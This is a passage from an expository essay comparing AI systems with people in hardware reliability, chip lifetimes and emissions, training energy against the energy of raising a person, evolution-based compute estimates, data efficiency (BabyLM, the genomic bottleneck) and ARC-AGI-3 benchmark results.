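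Scaling up undid much of that progress. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers, 100,000 chips should fail about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes. Either a larger system fails in more ways or the two figures cover different events. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes an estimate of every 30 minutes for a cluster of the same size.

Most interruptions are much less serious than a dead chip, and many clear up after a reboot. Others need repair by a human technician, much as people need medical care. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2 to 5% a month, many of which the vendor had to repair.

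### How a computation survives a broken machine

Engineers protect a training run from machine failures by saving checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights and whatever else training needs to continue, such as its place in the data. When a machine fails, the operators replace it, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open language model on 480 chips in 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. Hardware failed almost every week. The team replaced the faulty server with a spare and restarted training from the latest checkpoint.

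Saving too often wastes time and saving too rarely loses work. If each save takes *c* seconds, the interval between saves is *t*, failures come every *m* seconds on average and a restart takes *r* seconds, the share of time lost is roughly

*c* / *t* + *t* / (2*m*) + *r* / *m*

The middle term is there because a failure comes, on average, halfway through the interval between saves. The sum of the first two terms is smallest when *t* = √(2*cm*). With a failure every 18 minutes and saves that take, say, 10 seconds, the best interval is about two and a half minutes, and saving and redoing lost work together take about 14% of the time.

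The last term is the main problem because no choice of *t* reduces it. Restarting 100,000 chips took Meta up to 10 minutes, largely because every chip had to set up its connections again. If restarting takes 10 minutes out of every 18, only 44% of the time is left for training, even if saving takes no time.

Salpekar and colleagues cut the loss by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand chips. Each group trains a complete copy of the model on different data, and the groups regularly combine their adjustments to the weights. When a chip fails, only its group stops. That group then fetches the current weights from the others and contributes an adjustment of zero until it catches up, so all the copies end up identical. The stall fell from 10 minutes to 3, which raised useful time from 44% to 80%. Tests on 256 chips found no significant loss of quality in the finished model, although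 nobody has compared two full-size runs.

Checkpoints only help if the numbers in them are right. Memory chips store extra bits calculated from the data, so that if one bit in a group flips, the circuit can identify and correct it. As in DNA, a second record makes the first repairable. But a defective processor can also produce a wrong answer that looks normal, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), it interrupted Llama 3's training six times, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training.

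These faults are slow to find. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions by producing corrupted or invalid numbers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 weights out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. Engineers now run identical training steps several times on each suspect server and look for results that differ.

If a stroke kills part of a person's brain, surviving areas can sometimes take over the lost function, but there is no checkpoint from which to restore the brain as it was the week before.

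### How long a chip lasts

The environmental studies often assume that AI chips have short lives. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues use one to three years. They cite an anonymous Google engineer, a study of 18,688 chips in an older supercomputer that found an average of about 2.8 years to a serious failure, and the failures during Llama 3's training.

Llama 3's training record, however, suggests that chips typically last longer than one or two years. Problems with chips or their memory caused about 246 interruptions in 54 days, or some 1,660 a year among 16,000 chips. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, only about 10% would have been lost in a year. At that rate, about 73% would still be working after three years, though failure rates may rise as chips age.

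*DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It describes running a Llama model with 70 billion weights on discarded chips that cost $60 each, including the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

A chip can still work long after it has stopped being worth the electricity it uses, so accountants disagree about how long to count it as useful. Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years and $10,000 a year over three. By early 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft used six years for their servers and Meta used five and a half, while Amazon had shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by spreading the price over too many years, given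 that Nvidia brings out new chips every year or two. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Burry is right that new chips make old ones less valuable, but a chip that no longer trains the newest models can handle simpler requests for years. How long owners keep it depends mainly on demand. While computing is scarce, they have good reason to keep old chips running, but if it becomes plentiful, they will retire the older chips first.

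### One chip, hour by hour

Embodied emissions, the ones caused before a device is switched on, can be spread over its life in the same way as its price. Take an H100, with 164 kilograms of manufacturing emissions. In three years of continuous running it works for 26,280 hours, so each hour's share is

164,000 grams / 26,280 hours = 6.2 grams.

Nvidia gives a typical power of 5,600 watts for the eight-chip board, or 700 watts per chip. In an hour, each chip uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours, which causes 273 grams of emissions at the US average of 390 grams per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturing is therefore about 2% of the total. The table repeats the calculation for other lifetimes and for the French grid, which Falk and colleagues put at 90 grams per kilowatt-hour.

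| Grid and service life | Manufacturing, grams per hour | Electricity, grams per hour | Manufacturing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average, six years | 3.1 | 273 | 1% |
| US average, three years | 6.2 | 273 | 2% |
| France, three years | 6.2 | 63 | 9% |
| France, one year | 18.7 | 63 | 23% |

Including the rest of the server and the cooling hardly changes the American result. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes 13 grams an hour to manufacturing. This comes to 455 kilograms per chip over four years, so it probably includes a share of the server. The paper also multiplies the chip's electricity by 2.09 to cover the rest of the server and the cooling. Electricity then accounts for 570 grams an hour, and manufacturing is again about 2% of the total. Manufacturing's share would double if the chip were idle half the time and drew little power while idle. None of these figures includes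 the building.

Whether a chip is assumed to last three years or six therefore makes very little difference to its carbon footprint on an ordinary grid, though it matters a great deal to shareholders. On the same terms, GLM's 119 watt-hours per task would rise by the equivalent of two or three watt-hours, possibly somewhat more because its chips ran at less than full power while waiting for tools.

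### When to replace it

The low share for manufacturing seems to favor replacing chips early. Suppose a B200 can do an old chip's work with 200 watts less. Manufacturing the B200 causes 284 kilograms of emissions, as much as generating 728 kilowatt-hours of average US electricity. It would save that much electricity in about five months of continuous running. In France, where electricity is lower-carbon, offsetting the manufacturing emissions would take nearly two years.

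López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with a meter on a real server in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*. They trained an image-recognition model on five generations of Nvidia chips and calculated the effects on climate, water and metals over six years in three places. Whether an upgrade helped depended on the location, how heavily people used the machine and which effect they counted. An upgrade can reduce carbon emissions but use up more metal. The savings can disappear if the owner gives the faster chip more work.

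Better software often improved energy efficiency as much as a new chip did. Turning on lower-precision arithmetic and two other standard optimizations quadrupled the number of images an existing chip processed per joule. Switching off idle servers also saved considerable energy.

Discarded chips add to electronic waste, though they are still a small part of it. Nvidia sold more than a million AI cards in each quarter of 2025. If each card weighs 4 kilograms, the B200's share of its board's weight, a year's sales weigh more than 16,000 tonnes, not counting the rest of the servers. The world produced about 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, according to the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor*, and recycled less than a quarter of it through official channels. Falk and colleagues warn that their figures for disposal are probably too low, because the databases they used leave out illegal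 dumping.

Using chips for longer avoids some of the emissions from making new ones. *DumpsterCluster* counts no manufacturing emissions for second-hand chips, because it assigns those emissions to the chips' first use. Older chips use more electricity than newer ones for the same work, so reuse makes most sense where electricity is clean.

### Making another one

Data centres cannot make their own spare parts. Nvidia's account of the B200's emissions covers metal ores, silicon wafers, specialty gases, chip fabrication, memory, circuit boards and final assembly. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan and depend on printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A chip takes months to produce, but once it arrives, it can load a copy of a trained model and take over from the old chip within minutes.

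A new person needs no factory. Parents with enough food can have a child almost anywhere, and nearly every cell in the body contains the instructions for building it. But a child takes about two decades to become an adult who can take over someone's job, and is born with none of what the previous worker learned.

This makes replacing people slow but hard to interrupt. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, people would go on having children, while the world's AI chips would gradually fail without being replaced. At a failure rate of 10% a year, the upper estimate from Llama 3's training, half would be gone in under seven years.

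## Does it take more energy to raise a person or to train a model?

A body that runs at 100 watts for 25 years uses

100 watts × 219,000 hours = 22 million watt-hours,

or 22 megawatt-hours. Olin-Ammentorp, who treats 25 years as roughly one generation, equates this with the energy needed to train a model with ten billion weights. The figure is probably a little high, because a small child uses far less than 100 watts. The brain alone, at 20 watts, would use 4.4 megawatt-hours.

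The comparison with ten billion weights understates the energy needed to train today's models. Training energy grows with the amount of text as well as the number of weights, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers now train several models on more text than would make the best use of their computing power. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has only seven billion weights, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that training its base version took 315 megawatt-hours. That is as much energy as it takes to raise 14 people.

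Olin-Ammentorp focuses more on how many synapses or weights each learner can adjust for the energy it uses. A brain has 10,000 to 100,000 times as many synapses as the ten-billion-weight model has weights. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that this ratio may look inflated, since no single experience changes every synapse, but considers that selectivity an advantage. A brain changes only the regions an experience involves, while standard training adjusts all of a model's weights.

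### What training runs use

The leading companies have not published how much energy they used to train several recent models, so the best figures are for open models. Olmo 3's developers measured the power of each chip more than once a second, then added an allowance for other equipment and cooling. The final training runs for all versions of Olmo 3, the largest of which has 32 billion weights, used 1.95 gigawatt-hours in total.

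The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, used a rougher method. They multiplied the hours their chips ran by an assumed 560 watts, which leaves out cooling. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), training version 1.0 from scratch took about 5 gigawatt-hours.

For the largest runs there are only outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI put the training of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at 310 gigawatt-hours. The calculation is

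246 million chip-hours × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75.

The 700 watts is an H100's maximum power. The factor of 2.03 accounts for other computing equipment, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 for chips seldom running at their maximum. The number of chip-hours is the least certain figure, because Epoch AI inferred it from what was known about the previous model and from xAI's vague statements about how much more computing Grok 4 received.

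In July 2026 this was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, though newer models may well have used more. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

| Person or model | Megawatt-hours | Upbringings of 22 megawatt-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years, brain only | 4.4 | 0.2 | Calculated |
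| 25 years, whole body | 22 | 1 | Calculated |
| 25 years, body and food supply | 66–160 | 3–7 | Calculated |
| 25 years of an average American's total energy use | 2,000 | 92 | Calculated |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 59 | Published estimate |
| Olmo 3, final runs | 1,947 | 89 | Developer's measurements |
| Apertus 1.0 | 5,000 | 230 | Developer's estimate |
| Olmo 3, whole development | 12,300 | 560 | Developer's estimate |
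| Grok 4, final run | 310,000 | 14,000 | Inferred by outsiders |

Training any of these models took far more energy than one person's body uses while growing up. The comparison changes if we count all the energy used on a person's behalf, as the studies of writers' carbon footprints do. The average American accounts for about 81 megawatt-hours a year, including heating, transport and industry. Compared with 25 years at that rate, training GPT-3 took about two-thirds as much energy, Olmo 3's final runs about the same amount and Grok 4 about 150 times as much. The objection to counting a writer's holiday travel applies here too, since some of that energy doesn't contribute to a child's learning.

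### The runs nobody sees

The final training run uses a minor part of the energy that goes into developing a model. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the chip-hours spent on Olmo 3, not counting the machines that generated artificial training text. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had put the share at only about half. They attribute the increase to the number of stages in model training now, because each stage needs its own experiments. Trial runs took 68.5% of the chip-hours in the first stage, when the model learns from a huge body of text, and over 90% in the later stages.

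One of those later stages teaches a model to reason at length. The model writes many long practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each for Olmo 3, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The final stages specific to the 32-billion-weight reasoning model used 98 megawatt-hours, or about four and a half upbringings. The final stages for the ordinary chat version used 5.7 megawatt-hours, about a quarter of an upbringing.

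Company accounts show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on computing for research with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released. Those runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies.

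If xAI's proportions were similar and energy use followed spending, Grok 4's 310 gigawatt-hours would imply 1,400 to 3,200 gigawatt-hours for the research as a whole, as much energy as 60,000 to 150,000 upbringings. The range is rough, partly because chips often sit idle during experiments, which raises spending more than energy use. Some of the experiments will also have helped with later models, so attributing all of their energy to Grok 4 overstates its share.

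### Dividing by the work

Whether these totals matter depends on how much work shares them, as in the first section's formula:

energy per task = training energy ÷ number of tasks + running energy.

Suppose a model that took 310 gigawatt-hours to train, like Grok 4, stays in service for a year and uses 0.34 watt-hours to answer a message, the figure Altman gave for ChatGPT. A small service might receive a million messages a day. A popular one might receive over 2.5 billion, the volume ChatGPT had reached by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

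| Messages a day | Final training run, watt-hours per message | Total with running energy | Total with failed and exploratory runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 849 | 849 | 3,800–8,800 |
| 2.5 billion | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.8–3.9 |

For the small service, training accounts for nearly all the energy behind each answer, which equals what a human brain uses in 42 hours, not counting the failed runs. For the popular service, the final training run adds as much energy per message as answering it does, and the total equals what a brain uses in two minutes. Including the experiments raises that to between 5 and 12 minutes.

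OpenAI's disclosures allow a check on the highest figure. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If capacity grew steadily and always ran at full power, OpenAI used about 3,500 gigawatt-hours in 2024 for everything, including answering users. Dividing that total by a year of messages at the mid-2025 rate gives 3.8 watt-hours per message. Ostrovsky estimates much less, about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used in development. One reason for the difference is that the table counts all the energy for the largest known run and its experiments in a single year.

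The energy used to raise a person can't be spread over nearly as much work as the energy used to train a model. Someone who works 220 eight-hour days a year for forty years works 70,400 hours, so the 22 megawatt-hours of their upbringing add 311 watt-hours to each hour of work. The body uses another 100 watt-hours during that hour, for a total of 411. Working ten years longer would lower the upbringing's share only to about 250 watt-hours, while stopping after ten years would raise it to more than 1,200.

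The same formula gives a break-even point for the professional tasks in the fourth section, which took experts about 3.2 hours each. Counting a share of the energy used to raise her, an expert uses about 1,320 watt-hours per task. GLM 5.2 used 206 watt-hours of electricity per successful task. If training it took as much energy as training Grok 4, which is probably a harsh assumption for an open model, it would have to complete about 280 million such tasks before its average energy use per task, including training, fell below the expert's. An expert could complete about 22,000 of these tasks in a career, so the model would have to do the work of nearly 13,000 careers. Including failed and exploratory runs raises that to between 56,000 and 130,000 careers.

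That is a lot of work for one model, but a widely used one could easily do it. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly nine times 280 million. But over 70% of them are unrelated to work, and few of the rest replace three hours of an expert's time. A specialist model that a single company trains from scratch for its own staff would probably never reach the break-even point.

### Should people pay for evolution?

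Altman counted evolution as part of the energy it takes to train a human. Jesse Hoogland had made the same argument in *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* (2022). "Training the brain is called evolution", Hoogland wrote, and compared the amount of computing evolution required with the amount used to train GPT-3.

The estimate builds on the "biological anchors" of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast when AI might transform society by comparing the computing it needs with the computing done in nature. On Cotra's figures, GPT-3 performs about 10¹² FLOPs a second when it runs, about as many as a bee's brain. Hoogland therefore asked how much computing it took to evolve social insects, which appeared about 150 million years ago. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

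- the number of ancestral animals alive at any moment, 10¹⁹ to 10²³
- the FLOPs each one's nervous system performed a second, 100 to a million, which is about right for a tiny roundworm
- the number of seconds in 850 million years, about 3 × 10¹⁶

The result is between 10³⁸ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPs, while training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. Hoogland concluded that evolution was 15 to 22 orders of magnitude less efficient, although these rounded figures give 14.5 to 20.5.

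Even taken at face value, that compares the whole cost of evolution with the cost of a single model. Evolution's cost needs dividing too. Altman's hundred billion people who have ever lived would each bear between 10²⁷ and 10³³ FLOPs, which is between 2 and 2 million times the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Every other animal with a brain shares the bill as well. (Evolving a human presumably took more than evolving a bee, but the first 850 million years are already in the sum.)

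Several commenters on Hoogland's post objected to the comparison. One argued that a training run should be compared to a person's learning within a lifetime. In this view, the genome is like the program that defines a model and its training method, and what a child learns is like the weights. Another commenter, Slider, thought the evolution of brains was more like the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and would have counted the energy used by the brains of the scientists behind that progress.

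This comparison gives a very different result. In the Open Philanthropy report, Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second was probably enough to match a human brain. At that rate, a brain performs about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs in 25 years. That is two or three times as many as GPT-3's training took, but Grok 4's training took over 600 times as many as the brain. Hoogland replied that Cotra's own estimate for a lifetime was 10²⁹, four or five orders of magnitude more than training a model takes, but didn't explain why that number is about 100,000 times higher than the brain's speed multiplied by its years of learning.

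Training Grok 4 took about 70,000 times as much energy as raising a person, even if only the brain's energy is counted. The gap is much wider in energy than in computation because the brain performs more operations per joule. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.45 trillion FLOPs per joule for Grok 4, compared with 50 trillion for the brain on Carlsmith's assumption.

The lifetime comparison is better for estimating how much energy another worker would take, because producing one doesn't require repeating evolution or the invention of neural networks. An estimate of all the energy used historically can include evolution, but it should then also count earlier models, years of failed experiments, and the evolution of the people who wrote the training text on the machine's side.

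### The people who wrote the text

People did a great deal of work to write that text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even at that speed and wage, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training for most of the models, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024.

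Their assumptions are meant to keep the estimated cost low. Under the same assumptions, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

Kandpal and Raffel estimated how much AI companies might owe to writers, and their assumptions can also give an energy figure. They valued the text behind several recent models at over $10 billion. At $3.85 an hour, $10 billion would pay for 2.6 billion hours of writing. At 100 watts, the writers' bodies would use 260 gigawatt-hours in that time, a little less than Grok 4's final training run. If they wrote at Mark Twain's pace of 300 words an hour, they would use about 1,600 gigawatt-hours.

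The writers' share is much smaller in energy than in money because human labour costs far more than the energy it uses. An hour's wage of $3.85 would buy 38 kilowatt-hours of electricity at 10 cents each, while the writer's body uses a tenth of a kilowatt-hour in that hour.

Counting all this energy toward a model has the same problem as counting the energy of a childhood toward a worker. People wrote the text for other readers, and most of them would have written it even if language models had never existed. The same web pages have also been used to train many models, so each model should be assigned only a share of the energy. A student also learns from books that other people spent years writing, and the 22 megawatt-hours leave out the energy behind those books. If the comparison includes the energy behind a model's training text, it should include the energy behind the student's books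 too.

However, the energy people use to write new text specifically for training counts toward the model's training energy, because training is the reason they do the work. This includes the energy used by experts whom a company pays to write and grade answers.

### How many people does it take to make a champion?

The 22 megawatt-hour figure also depends on one upbringing producing one capable worker. Another commenter on Hoogland's post argued that this isn't true of rare skills, with the board game Go as the main example. A training run of Google DeepMind's MuZero program produces an agent that can beat any human at Go every time, whereas producing one human champion takes a large population of players, nearly all of whom never reach the top.

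The commenter's upper limit was the 1.4 billion people in the main Go-playing countries, the middle figure was the roughly hundred million who know the game, and the lower limit was the tens of thousands of children who enter full-time Go schools hoping to become professionals. A champion stays on top for five or ten years before declining with age, and then the whole process has to produce another, whereas the program stays as good as it was when its training ended.

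Even the lower limit changes the energy comparison. If 10,000 students train for five years each, their bodies use about 44 gigawatt-hours, as much as it takes to raise 2,000 people. To match that, training a Go program would have to use more than 20 times the energy of Olmo 3's final runs. Once trained, a strong program can run on a laptop, which uses more power than a champion's brain but less than the champion's whole body.

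A Go program also doesn't need to learn from human players. In May 2017, a version of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Soon afterwards, a newer version that had learned only by playing against itself won 89 of 100 games against that version, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

Others in the thread replied that people also learn many other skills. A Go professional can cook, file a tax return and judge distances without having needed a separate training run for any of these. The commenter answered that a buyer who wants only Go has no use for those skills, so the energy spent learning them counts as extra.

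Whether a person's general abilities should count in the comparison depends on what the work requires. Someone who needs a single skill at the highest level has little use for them, so the program is an efficient use of energy. Running a small office, however, depends mostly on those general abilities.

The energy total for a Go champion should include the years that unsuccessful students spent on Go, but not their whole upbringings. Students who leave a Go school become teachers or engineers, and their childhoods then count towards that work. The figure of 44 gigawatt-hours therefore leaves out the rest of their upbringings. Failed training runs are less useful afterwards, although researchers learn from them.

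Some of the failure in the calculation also comes from using a champion as the standard. Only one person can be the best, however well everyone plays, so a high failure rate among those trying to become champion is weak evidence of how well people learn. The commenter replied that the machine still passes a level of skill that nearly all of them miss, and that a buyer pays for that level. But the argument is much weaker for ordinary work. Most adults can learn to process invoices, so an employer doesn't need to train thousands of them to find one who can.

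The claim that a program never needs a replacement also fits Go better than office work. The rules of Go stay the same, but a language model's knowledge goes out of date and competitors release better models. Training a successor from scratch every year at Grok 4's scale would use another 310 gigawatt-hours a year. Successors can take much less energy when they start from existing weights, as *Apertus 1.5* did. Its logged runs used 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 5 for version 1.0.

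## Why do people learn from so much less data, and what do they inherit?

Home recordings of American families, which Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017, suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, rounds this up to 100 million. Large language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Alibaba trained Qwen 3, the family of models in the second section's energy comparison, on 36 trillion tokens. At two tokens a word, that is about 18 trillion words, or 180,000 times the BabyLM figure.

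Sample efficiency is how little experience or data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The ratio of 180,000 is a poor measure of it because the child and the model don't reach the same level. Qwen 3 handles 119 languages and dialects, writes programs and recalls facts from more fields than a 12-year-old knows about. A fair test has to compare either the skill both learners reach with the same data or the data each needs to reach the same skill.

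### The same number of words

The BabyLM Challenge has entrants train language models on about as much language as a child receives. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a main track with 100 million words and a smaller one with 10 million. The standard text includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia. Entrants could train a model on the full text at most about ten times, since a child doesn't hear the same sentence hundreds of times.

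The models did well on grammar. One test, BLiMP, pairs sentences such as "the keys to the drawer are here" and "the keys to the drawer is here", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one. Some models trained on about as much language as a child encounters scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on trillions of tokens. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-scale dataset, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's.

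They did worse at using language. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they scored below both people and the large Llama. They were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. They could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the circuits behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So models can learn grammar without trillions of words, but they seem to need far more words than a child hears before they can learn quickly from a few examples.

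Progress within the budget has been slow. In 2025, no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning design on language tasks. The best new entry scored 58.4, against 63.0 for the older design. Many teams tried to copy childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, but changes to the network or its training objective worked better. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by May the best English grammar score in the new multilingual track was 80.75%, where guessing gives 50%. It also reports 85.97% for a French model on a French test, but the two tests differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

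Because BabyLM limits rereading, it doesn't test whether more computing could make up for less text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the text at 200 million tokens, close to BabyLM's text limit, and studied how good a model could get with unlimited computing. Rereading the text and enlarging the model both helped at first and then hurt, as the model began to memorize. A penalty on large weights, 30 times stronger than usual, prevented this. Training several models on the same text from different random starts and averaging their predictions helped further.

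Kim and colleagues projected that, with unlimited computing, the best combination would match the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much text. They also trained a single model to imitate a group of eight, a technique called distillation, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement. The gain was larger when they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics, where a group trained on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method with 73 billion.

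A factor of 5 or 17 is useful to companies, because the computing they use for training grows about fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. But a factor of that size leaves most of a 180,000-fold gap in place, and achieving it takes more energy. Training eight models on the text 16 times each takes 128 times the computing of training one model of the same size on it once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) continues this line of work.

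### Seeing and hearing

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig eyes that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Two eyes would send 2.5 megabytes a second. Over 12 years, at 14 waking hours a day, that comes to

2.5 megabytes × 221 million seconds = about 550 terabytes.

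Qwen 3's 18 trillion words of training data, at six bytes a word, fill about 108 terabytes. Measured in bytes, the child gets five times as much data as the model, which reverses the sample-efficiency gap.

The count is misleading, though, because most of those bits are redundant. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, and it hardly changes from one moment to the next. Text carries far more useful information per byte. A child could stare at a bush for a week without learning what the 27-byte sentence "those berries are poisonous" would teach them.

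Blind and deaf children provide a better test of how much sight contributes to language learning than counting bits does. Children born blind miss nearly all of those 550 terabytes and still learn to talk, though their first words typically come some months late. Deaf children who have no access to a sign language receive all of that visual data but don't learn a full language from it. Sight evidently helps children work out what words refer to, but they still need exposure to a language.

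Adding pictures has not helped small models much either. BabyLM's multimodal track supplies 2.9 million captioned images and keeps the total at 100 million words. The better of the organizers' two models scored 55.8 on language tasks, about the same as a plain text-only model (55.4) and well below the best text-only design (63.0). No entrant in the track beat the organizers' models in 2024 or 2025. This is weak evidence against the value of sight, since the models had different designs and captioned photographs lack much of what a child experiences, such as hearing "cup" while a parent holds one out, then taking it and dropping it.

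### What fits in a genome

Evolution gives every child a head start, but the genome that carries it is small. It has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

The human genome holds about as much data as 130 million words of text. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses could store 59 to 590 terabytes, which is 76,000 to 760,000 times as much. Most of what an adult brain holds therefore cannot have come from the genome.

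The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. For each synapse, the list would need 37 bits to identify which of about 100 billion neurons it leads to. For 100 trillion synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A tiny roundworm's genome could hold such a list, because the worm has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Its list would take up roughly 8 kilobytes, and its genome holds 25 megabytes.

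Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome cannot specify each connection, so it has to pass on rules for making them, such as which types of cell should connect to which others nearby. The brain can apply one rule millions of times. The genome also passes on ways of learning, including what feels rewarding and what a newborn looks at first. Such rules can still determine a good deal of behaviour. Zador's examples include spiders that hatch ready to hunt and two species of mouse that dig differently shaped burrows. Pups raised by foster parents of the other species still dig their own species' burrow.

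Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). The method has four steps:

1. Give every unit in a large network a short label made of ones and zeros.
2. Build a second, much smaller network, the "genome", which takes the labels of two units and puts out the weight of the connection between them.
3. Train the large network on a task, then train the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
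4. Use the small network to build a new large one, and repeat.

The small networks held several orders of magnitude fewer numbers than the large ones they described, yet the large networks built from them could come close to a fully trained network's performance before any training of their own. On the harder problems, but not the simple ones, these large networks also adapted better to new tasks and data, probably because the bottleneck let through only the general features of the circuit.

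The experiment makes it plausible that a small genome could carry a large head start. It doesn't show how evolution produced one, because step 3 writes what a network learned during its life directly into its genome. Animals can't do that and depend instead on selection over many generations, which takes an enormous amount of computation, as estimated in the previous section.

Experiments with apes give more direct evidence that the head start matters for language. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, and treated the two alike for nine months. Gua learned to respond to dozens of phrases but never spoke. A chimpanzee's throat partly explains this, but later chimpanzees that were taught signs instead learned a hundred or more and still showed little evidence of grammar. Something in the human genome lets a child learn much more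 from the same words, and a language model starts without it.

### Choosing what to try

A model in training reads whatever its developers give it, mostly in random order, whereas a child can ask a question, look again, or repeat the part that went wrong. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein showed how much this active role can matter for sight. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its harness pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to judge depth and to put out their paws to meet a surface, but the passengers did not until they had spent some time moving freely.

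A language model working as an agent can also choose what to try, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, tests how well it chooses. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games assume a basic sense of objects, shapes and simple physics, but use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions that takes compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the total.

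In March 2026 people could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading models scored below 1%. That gap closed within six months. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games.

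ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This made the baseline demanding, because it excluded the many people who got stuck. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only two of the 12 people who tried one game finished all its levels, while nine of 13 finished another.

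Scores still depend heavily on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. With a provider's adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
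| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the standard harness, at 81.2%. The adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

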